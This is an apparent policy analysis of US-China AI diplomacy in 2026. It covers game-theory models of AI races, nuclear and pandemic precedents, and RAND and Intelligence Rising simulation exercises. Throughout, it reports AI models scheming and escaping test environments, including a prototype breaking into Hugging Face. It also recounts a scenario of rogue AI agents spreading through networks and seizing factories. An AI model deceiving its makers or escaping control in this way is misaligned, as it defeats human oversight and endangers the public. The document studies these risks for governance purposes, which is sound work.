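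The effect on Chinese developers could be large. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November report in The Business Times of Singapore. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few because China wanted to build its own chips.

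The report's headline also mentions distillation, the copying of American models that Washington is trying to stop. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property and the risks of frontier models to top the agenda, but the Chinese list of eight results does not mention intellectual property. The results also do not cover export controls on chips, as Wang Yong, a professor at Peking University, told the Global Times in September. He expected chips to remain central to later talks and the issue to be very hard to resolve.

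Bessent sees no contradiction between these measures and the dialogue. After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that part of China's capability derives from American chips and models, cutting off access to them would also make it less risky for American companies to pause. But this would serve the cause of restraint only if the United States then used its lead to slow down, and in Shenzhen Trump argued against rules that might make anyone do so.

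### How Beijing sees loss of control

Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, lists among future risks an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The framework is not binding, but it describes the danger about as plainly as any Western government has.

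Xi raised human control again at both autumn summits, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position in Shenzhen with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. On the published record, Xi sounds more worried than Trump, but his statements commit him to little. "Human control" can mean the ability to shut down a model, a person's approval before a weapon fires, or the state's authority over the companies that build AI. Xi has not said which he means, and he has not publicly offered to hold back any Chinese system to preserve human control.

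The Chinese statements did not use the summer's incidents as an example either. The September list and Xinhua's account from Shenzhen mention neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. All the disclosed cases involved American models, so Beijing could easily have argued that American companies were careless, but it did not do so in these texts. Diplomatic courtesy may explain this, since both governments were trying to stabilise relations at the time.

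Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Those partnerships can't have prompted the talks, because the two leaders had already agreed to them in May. But the same commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and in November it did. They also expected the controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, which fits Bessent's account of the weak demand for H200s.

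On 12 November, four days before the new chip rule, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed dialogue to prevent misuse but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. An official in Beijing who had read it would have had good reason to suspect that the next American warning about a dangerous model was meant to justify another export restriction.

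### What the incidents added

The incidents cannot have caused the dialogue, which dates from May. Xi's September visit was also settled in outline by then. Even without the break-in at Hugging Face, Bessent and He would very probably have met in September and announced AI talks of some kind.

The incidents more plausibly shaped what the talks were about. In May the Chinese Foreign Ministry described a dialogue on AI in general. By September there was a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent listed runaway agents first among the risks and discussed the recent Hugging Face case in the same interview. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the other risks he listed concerned people who misuse AI, and Xi had also stressed misuse. Fear of AI-assisted hacking would have justified a direct line even if no model had escaped from a test.

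Trump's tone changed too, but slowly. Eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure he was still talking about a hoax. In October he created a task force on the technology, and in early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, the same condition he had always attached to slowing down. The incidents may have contributed by adding to public concern, which ABC News describes as growing before the September summit. Warnings from AI executives, several of whom dined with Xi at the White House, may also have contributed, or Trump may simply have wanted something to announce in Shenzhen.

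The incidents had clearer effects on companies than on the US or Chinese government. OpenAI held back its own models without waiting for a treaty or a government order.

### Which outcomes occurred

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not jointly restrained AI development or release. The dialogue and the channel let them discuss limits, and the reported military understanding covers only the use of AI. Sarah Kreps told ABC News she thought further steps were unlikely soon because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI essential to their global position.

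American companies voluntarily showed some one-sided restraint, though the president had publicly argued against the reasons for it. The two governments mostly kept racing. Washington widened its chip controls, Bessent defended the American lead as a safety measure, and China kept building its own chip industry.

The companies and the British institute published the summer's findings, but outsiders cannot rule out that other findings were kept secret. No government took ownership of a leading AI developer, and there is no public evidence that the United States or China sabotaged the other's AI development. The chip rule slows Chinese laboratories, as sabotage would, but it is public, so Beijing can complain about it at the next summit, which the two leaders expect to hold in Miami in mid-December.

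## In theory, does a shared danger make rivals slow down or speed up?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government slowed its AI developers after the 2026 incidents. Their leaders may have misjudged the danger, but sensible leaders can also keep racing when both sides recognise the danger. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how large a danger must be, and what other conditions must hold, before stopping becomes the sensible choice.

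### An example with numbers

Two states must each choose to slow or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow, each gets 5 points of whatever it values, such as wealth and security. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10 points, which is worth 5 on average. But if either state races, there is a chance r of a disaster in which each loses 100 points and neither wins anything. Losing control of a scheming model could be such a disaster.

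A state that races alone therefore gets 10 × (1 − r) − 100 × r on average, which is 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 when r is 2%. The other values in the table come from similar calculations.

| The state's choice | Its rival's choice | Average result at r = 2% | Average result at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Slow | 7.8 | −1 |
| Slow | Race | −2 | −10 |
| Race | Race | 2.9 | −5.5 |

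At 2%, each state does better by racing, whether its rival slows (a payoff of 7.8 against 5) or races (2.9 against −2). Both therefore race and get 2.9 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

At 10%, a state does better to slow if its rival slows (5 against −1). It still does better to race if its rival races (−5.5 against −10), because the disaster may happen anyway and racing at least gives it a chance of the prize. This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the real race to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for much the same reason.

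The switch comes where racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint. This happens when 10 − 110r = 5, so r is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Evidence that raised both states' estimates from 0.5% to 3% would make the danger look six times greater but change neither state's decision. A much smaller rise, from 4% to 5%, would make restraint possible.

Whether a state slows down would still depend on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose a state that puts r at 10% thinks its rival will slow with probability p. Slowing is then worth 15p − 10 on average and racing is worth 4.5p − 5.5, so slowing is better only if p is above 43%. At r = 5% the state would need to be 90% confident that its rival will slow, and at r = 20% only 19% confident.

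### Both sides have to believe the warning

Suppose one state believes that r is 10% while the other believes it is 2%. The second state races, because at 2% racing is better whatever its rival does. The first state can predict this, so it races too, expecting a payoff of −5.5 instead of the −10 it would expect from slowing down alone. It still believes in the danger but cannot remove it on its own.

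Two governments that both believe a finding may still race if neither knows what the other thinks. Suppose Beijing privately accepts an American finding and would not slow down otherwise, but Washington sees only a 30% chance that Beijing has accepted it. Washington needs 43% to slow down, so it races. If Beijing expects this, it races as well. Each government has to believe the finding, know that the other believes it, and know that the other knows this. Game theorists call this common knowledge. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American think tank RAND, argues that the United States and China need a way to establish common knowledge before they can cooperate. A joint public statement about a finding would therefore help more than two private briefings. After Shenzhen, each government published its own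 version of what the leaders had agreed.

### Is one racer as dangerous as two?

The example assumes that the risk of disaster is the same whether one state races or both do. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation. If each state's AI carried its own independent 10% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 19% if both raced. Racing against a racer would then be worth about −15, compared with −10 for slowing. Slowing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither state would need to trust the other. The two risks may not be independent, though. If a Chinese developer trained its model on the outputs of an American one, both models might fail for the same reason, and the total risk would be closer to 10%.

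Competition may also create the danger, since a state that races alone has time for careful checks. If the risk is 3% with one racer and 10% with two, racing alone is now worth 6.7, which beats the 5 from mutual restraint, but a state whose rival is racing does better to slow (−3) than to race (−5.5). Each state wants to be the only one racing, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A leader in that game gains by appearing impossible to stop, so announcing that the country will race whatever happens could be a calculated move.

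### How large is the prize, and how bad is defeat?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for the switch. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes possible once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(k + 1). That threshold is 10% at k = 9 and 1% at k = 99. In the worked example, winning brings 5 more points than mutual restraint and disaster brings 105 fewer, so k is 21 and the switch comes at 1/22.

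The post answers a claim by Hunter Ash that restraint cannot hold unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That would be right only if disaster were no worse than victory would be good. The post supports its hopeful conclusion mainly with the views of AI company heads, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the danger at 10% or more. But governments would have to make the agreement, and in September Trump was still calling such fears a hoax.

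The rule does not depend on how badly the loser fares, so the switch in the worked example stays at 4.5%. But a worse defeat means that restraint requires much more trust. If coming second left a state with −100 points instead of 0, a state that put r at 10% would need to be 89% sure that its rival would hold back, up from 43%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which states that see coming second as infinitely bad rationally abandon safeguards to go faster. This argument is the strongest part of the case that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made in 2024. He thought that a state a few months behind might fall behind permanently, which would make any arms control agreement too easy to break.

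Others doubt that the prize is so large. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, says the case for racing combines several claims: that AI could give one state complete dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon, and that trying would be worthwhile even after China reacted. He is most doubtful of the third, noting that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. If the winner in the example got only 7 points and the loser 3, the switch would come at 1.9%, and a state that put r at 10% would need only 17% confidence in its rival. So people who expect AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage have less reason to race than people who expect it to decide the future.

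### What information does to a race

A rival would learn something from a scheming report about both the danger and how capable the developer's models are. These two kinds of information can have opposite effects on its pace.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability that depends on how much safety the team gave up. For two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, with capabilities that vary between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams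 know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

This does not mean that developers should hide evidence of scheming, because every team in this race already understands the danger and the only harmful information is about who is ahead. But a company that reports scheming in an unreleased model also reveals that it has that model, as OpenAI did when it described the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that news about a rival's capability can reduce risk as well as raise it, since states that learn they are far apart compete less. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

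*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises when the best AI is ahead of safety research, and it grows with the gap. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At a middling level, both racing and pacing (keeping in step with safety research) are stable, and at a high level only pacing is. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. With the paper's illustrative numbers, raising the speed of safety research from half to nine-tenths of the fastest possible AI development cuts the danger needed to sustain pacing to a fifth of its previous level.

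The two economists then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that cheats can use that time to build a lead that the other cannot erase, so at middling risk pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. For example, if a company doing safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a rival that races unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

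They also assume that the danger comes from AI that already exists, so a company that pauses stays at risk until safety research catches up. In the worked example, slowing removes the danger at once. If safety is far enough behind, the leader does better to keep racing, even if it would have slowed down had the warning come earlier. A late discovery of scheming could therefore fail to produce restraint even if it was frightening enough to justify it.

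### Does a close race favour a truce?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that rivals facing a shared danger have reason to slow down when they are nearly tied. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled recent American ones. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner with half a mile left should race an opponent with ten miles left, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Some people object that each step ahead in AI may be worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first steps away from a tie would then be worth the least, and a rival could match them.

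Their argument requires only that each country fear the other's victory. Evidence of scheming would add a danger from AI itself, which would strengthen the argument. They propose a laboratory that the two countries would own and run together. If it worked, it would also solve the problem of getting both countries to believe the evidence, because staff from both would see the same model misbehave.

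Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level. Such rivals can also have the most to gain from a truce, even though they have a strong incentive to break it. Roussel and colleagues describe four situations: both states pause; both race; either of those outcomes is stable, as in the assurance game; or the leader pauses for safety while the laggard races to overtake it, which they call subversion.

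Their formulas show why the state that is behind is less willing to agree to a pause. Under their most competitive settings, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and two evenly matched states would pause together if each considered a catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers a joint pause however mild it thinks a catastrophe would be, because the pause preserves its advantage. The state behind could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, so it agrees only if it considers a catastrophe at least about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the United States is ahead, evidence of scheming would have to alarm Beijing more than Washington for both to pause, but the incidents of 2026 all involved American models.

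### Pressure as a route to restraint

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote shortly before the May 2026 summit, proposes a dialogue limited to safety, alongside export controls tight enough to extend the American lead from about 8 months to 18 or 24. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, argues that China will not limit itself while it thinks it can catch up, but would welcome limits on both countries if it feared American AI. As evidence, he cites the 2024 talks, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

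Some of the theory supports McGuire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. But a wider gap would also give Beijing less reason to accept a pause that locked in its inferior position. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of technology. When the rewards of leadership are high, that bargain works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow, so McGuire's policy could rule it out. Pressure may also reduce trust, as Chinese complaints about American export controls suggest.

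McGuire argues against waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, after which the Americans and Soviets quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He is right that nobody should plan on a catastrophe. But he does not consider a less harmful shock, such as evidence of scheming that both governments could examine before anyone was hurt.

### Would a faster race be safer?

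Sarah Kreps's argument for speed, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, depends on openness. She assumes that rivals can see test results, computing use and other signs of progress well enough to update their expectations. She also expects mature AI to help governments simulate crises and foresee how their rivals will react. She concedes that a state may lose out if it is open while its rival hides, and that Beijing might prefer secrecy. States in the race face the same risk if they slow down alone, so speed by itself would not produce the openness her argument needs.

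Scheming is a particular problem for Kreps's argument. A model that conceals its aims would be a poor source of shared forecasts, and two governments relying on such models might become confident in the same mistake. She also assumed in 2025 that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period she wants to shorten is already short, and there is less to gain by hurrying.

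Miles Brundage's reply in the same collection points to what companies already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures explain part of the change, but Brundage thinks competition explains some of it too. The policies resemble the assurance game, because each company promises to be cautious if the others are.

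*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build enough resilience to survive whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win or slow it. Coming second would then be less harmful, so restraint would require less trust.

### What the calculations leave out

| Study | Who competes | What is missing |
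|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of equally hostile teams | Doubt about the danger; the chance to change course |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | Different views of the danger; private information; companies |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states, one of them ahead | Different views of the danger; repeated decisions; domestic politics |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | Governments; harm to the public |

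The number of companies matters because a state cannot slow down unless its developers do. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors usually raise the risk, and several American companies compete with one another and with China. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September, each had to consider its American rivals too. A government could solve this domestic problem more easily than the international one, since it can impose the same rule on every developer within its borders.

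Domestic politics can prevent a state from acting on its own interests. Roussel and colleagues note that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, so a ruling party may prefer a visible lead now to a safer outcome that its successors would enjoy. Evidence of scheming could change those incentives if it frightened voters. But the calculations assume that each state is a single person with settled preferences, so they can't be used to predict whether that would happen.

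Both governments are also unsure who is ahead and by how much, since the strongest models are often unreleased. Roussel and colleagues suspect this uncertainty makes a joint pause easier, in line with Armstrong's result that ignorance of capabilities is safest. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests it makes a pause harder to keep, because each side could be building a lead in secret. Two governments might therefore agree to a pause more easily while unsure who is ahead, but then need much better information about each other to trust that it is holding.

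## How have governments reacted to earlier warnings, and to simulated ones?

Game theory can show when restraint would make sense, but not whether governments restrain themselves after a warning. Since 1945, governments have received several warnings about technologies that could harm people far beyond their borders. One warning led to a new international rule within five months, another led to one after nine years, and some led to none.

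### Three nuclear warnings

The atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were one of the clearest warnings governments have had, though only the United States had the weapon. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted.

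*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from this history, reports the view that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Both sides' behaviour fits that view. Within two weeks of the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin had set up a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Americans exploded two more at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. The bombing of Japan frightened some people into proposing world control, but it persuaded Moscow that it needed its own bomb, which it first tested in August 1949.

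The second warning came from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, codenamed Castle Bravo, which released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose 23 crew fell ill. One of them died that September. The US government held the weapon's data, but Japanese scientists analysed ash that the boat had brought home. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing.

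The countries doing the testing moved much more slowly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in 1958, the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the three signed a treaty in August 1963, more than nine years after Bravo. The Cuban missile crisis had also happened by then, so fallout was not the only reason for the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because seismographs could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. All three countries could therefore keep improving their weapons through underground tests.

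Chernobyl produced the fastest agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. Swedish officials traced the contamination to the Soviet Union, which issued a short statement that evening. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident likely to spread radiation across its borders. The Soviet Union signed it, but the convention did not require any country to close a reactor, and it left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. Moscow was also giving up a secrecy it could no longer rely on, because its attempt to conceal Chernobyl had just failed publicly.

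In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident, but they put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted much of it to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise the power when inserted. Scott Bessent's remark in September 2026 that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in resembles the first Soviet account. Both the operators and the managers had made mistakes. But other reactors shared Chernobyl's flawed design, and an explanation that focused on the staff gave their owners little reason to check for it.

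### Two outbreaks, a leak and a pause

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the convention that bans biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed a violation. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The US government voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. When Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

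By that time the Soviet weapons programme had grown, and the convention still has no inspection system. Of these cases, Sverdlovsk is the closest to scheming discovered inside a secretive laboratory. The harm stayed local, the state held almost all the evidence and had a military reason to lie, and an innocent explanation was available.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Beijing reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003 but understated the number of cases in the capital until April, when a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that military hospitals were hiding cases. The disease killed nearly 800 people across several continents. In May 2005 the WHO's members adopted revised health regulations that addressed concealment. Governments must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing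 it, and the WHO may use reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

Those regulations were in force when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local health authority's website. A few days later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Outsiders heard about the disease sooner than they had about SARS, which suggests that the rules and better surveillance helped. But the WHO could not compel disclosure or inspect hospitals, and the virus spread beyond China during those weeks. WHO members amended the regulations in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. The United States rejected the amendments and decided to leave the WHO.

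The case that did the least harm led to an actual pause. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Nobody fell ill, but in January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The field was small enough for its leading figures to sign a single letter, most of them depended on public grants, and none of them expected to lose a fortune or a war by waiting a year. They resumed in 2013, after journals published both studies and several governments tightened their rules.

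### Which conditions would a scheming finding meet?

Four conditions seem to matter: people abroad could see the harm, outsiders could detect it for themselves, there was a limit that others could check, and accepting that limit meant giving up little strategic advantage.

| Case | Visible harm | Independent detection | Checkable limit | Small strategic loss | Joint rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
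| Atomic control, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Only by intrusive inspection | No | None |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes, except underground | Yes, once underground tests were exempt | Partial test ban after nine years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Only locally | Hardly | No | No | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes | Duty to notify after five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Stronger duty to notify after two years |
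| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Amended regulations after four years |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | No | Not needed, since the researchers published | Partly | Yes | None between states; a voluntary pause of a year |

Visible harm was plainly not enough to make a warning succeed, since the warning after Hiroshima failed even though the harm was as visible as at Chernobyl. Strategic loss best separates the warnings that succeeded from those that failed. Warnings failed, however frightening they were, when the proposed rule would have frozen a rival in second place or exposed a weapons programme. Seven famous cases can't prove this pattern, though, and anyone choosing which conditions to compare already knows how each case ended.

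A scheming finding would do badly on most of them. It might involve little or no visible harm. Outsiders could detect an attack on their own computers, as Hugging Face did, but they couldn't identify the motive behind it unless the model was open-weight. The evidence could come from outside the United States. WIRED reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had also escaped its test environment.

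How much a government would lose strategically depends on what governments ask of each other. A joint pause resembles Baruch's plan, with the United States ahead and China wary of being held in second place. A duty to report serious incidents resembles the Chernobyl convention, because it limits no one's models. Past cases therefore give more reason to expect a reporting rule than a pause, and the incident channel is a reporting measure. But governments signed the Chernobyl convention knowing that foreign instruments would detect the fallout from any accident they hid, and scheming produces nothing similar for other countries to detect.

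### A robot insurgency, four times over

No government has yet had to respond to proven scheming, so researchers have asked officials to simulate a response. RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 places, 17 went to current or former American officials and the rest to analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

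The game has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computers for unknown reasons and taking over factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks. They judged these responses incompatible, since a government can't mobilise against China while asking for its help. They could agree immediately only on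 measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

In every run the players wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion. In every run some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly, because they thought only AI could stop an attack by AI, so a warning could speed up a race even among people who fully believe it. No run ended with the players treating a halt to AI development as the obvious remedy.

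The exercise makes cooperation look easier than it would be. In the second turn the organisers told the players for certain that an AI was responsible, whereas real officials would argue about the cause for weeks, perhaps while a model tried to mislead them. Nobody played China, so the exercise couldn't test whether Beijing would respond to the back channel the players wanted. The scenario also begins with civilian deaths, so it resembles Chernobyl more than the discovery of a few incriminating lines in a company's log. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise to find out what information and plans officials would need, and don't present it as a forecast.

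*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a second game in the series, which kept the rivalry but removed the attack. The players learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already done so and asked for government support. Given the same briefing, players who worried most about the danger to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct the Chinese programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a later game, run ten times with 119 participants, about a virus made with AI. That game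 is more relevant to misuse by people than to models with aims of their own.

### The Intelligence Rising games

RAND's players all represented the American side. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, teams play rival governments and companies, so each team has opponents who respond to its moves. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

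No team in those games delayed the release of an AI system because of imminent safety concerns. Few games produced an international agreement, and teams often broke the ones they reached. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that cooperation between countries is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that unexpected crises can abruptly change the course of a game.

The finding about delays is the most discouraging from any of these exercises, but it comes from facilitators' experience, not a controlled experiment. Players in a game about an AI race may race because they think that is the point of the game, and no real lives are at stake. Real companies have already behaved differently, as OpenAI did when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

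### What experts expect

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and experienced forecasters in May and June 2026. They thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. The survey did not cover how governments would respond to one, but two other surveys from the same months come closer to doing so.

The Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign-policy experts what would change their view of AI's future up to 2035, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make the world's rules on AI more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. But more than 80% expected little coherence to begin with, with a median score of 29 out of 100, so the rules might still be fragmented even after an improvement. Over 60% also thought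 such an accident would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. That could happen because governments restrain developers or take charge of them, and the answers don't show which the experts had in mind.

Respondents most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely trigger for binding rules among many countries. But about 84% of those who gave a location lived in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. It also closed in mid-June, five weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the answers don't reflect that summer's incidents.

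*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom serve or have served in the American government. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents were clear that no institution has a way to act on a warning sign of lost control, but disagreed about whether such a sign would appear in time.

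These are the kind of people who would have to respond if the scenario in RAND's game really happened, and they are already alarmed. So ignorance of the danger may not be the main obstacle in Washington. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, which probably favoured people who take AI seriously. Even so, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, compared with 39% who named people gradually ceding control to AI. An adviser with those priorities would probably suspect foreign interference first when a model misbehaved.

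A much smaller experiment suggests that a crisis could make people more hopeful about cooperation and more willing to use force. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a chat group linked to LessWrong. About half first read a scenario in which China's AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control the Chinese military. They put the chance that the United States and China will pause AI development together within 100 years at 19%, against 13% among the rest. They also gave higher odds to mutual inspections (28% against 23%). But 38% of those who read the scenario, about eight people, authorised a military strike on China. The groups were so small that the differences could easily shrink in a larger study, and the scenario described a Chinese breakthrough, not a model that had deceived its makers.

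### Do warning shots work?

Nate Soares, who called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, had argued four years earlier that such events would achieve little. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 as a test case. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments still did not ban gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that can make them more dangerous. Soares argues that a ban should have been easy, because governments fund much of the work and only a handful of researchers care about it. He sees little reason to expect governments to do better with AI, which has enormous commercial forces behind it and for which the case for expecting disaster is more abstract.

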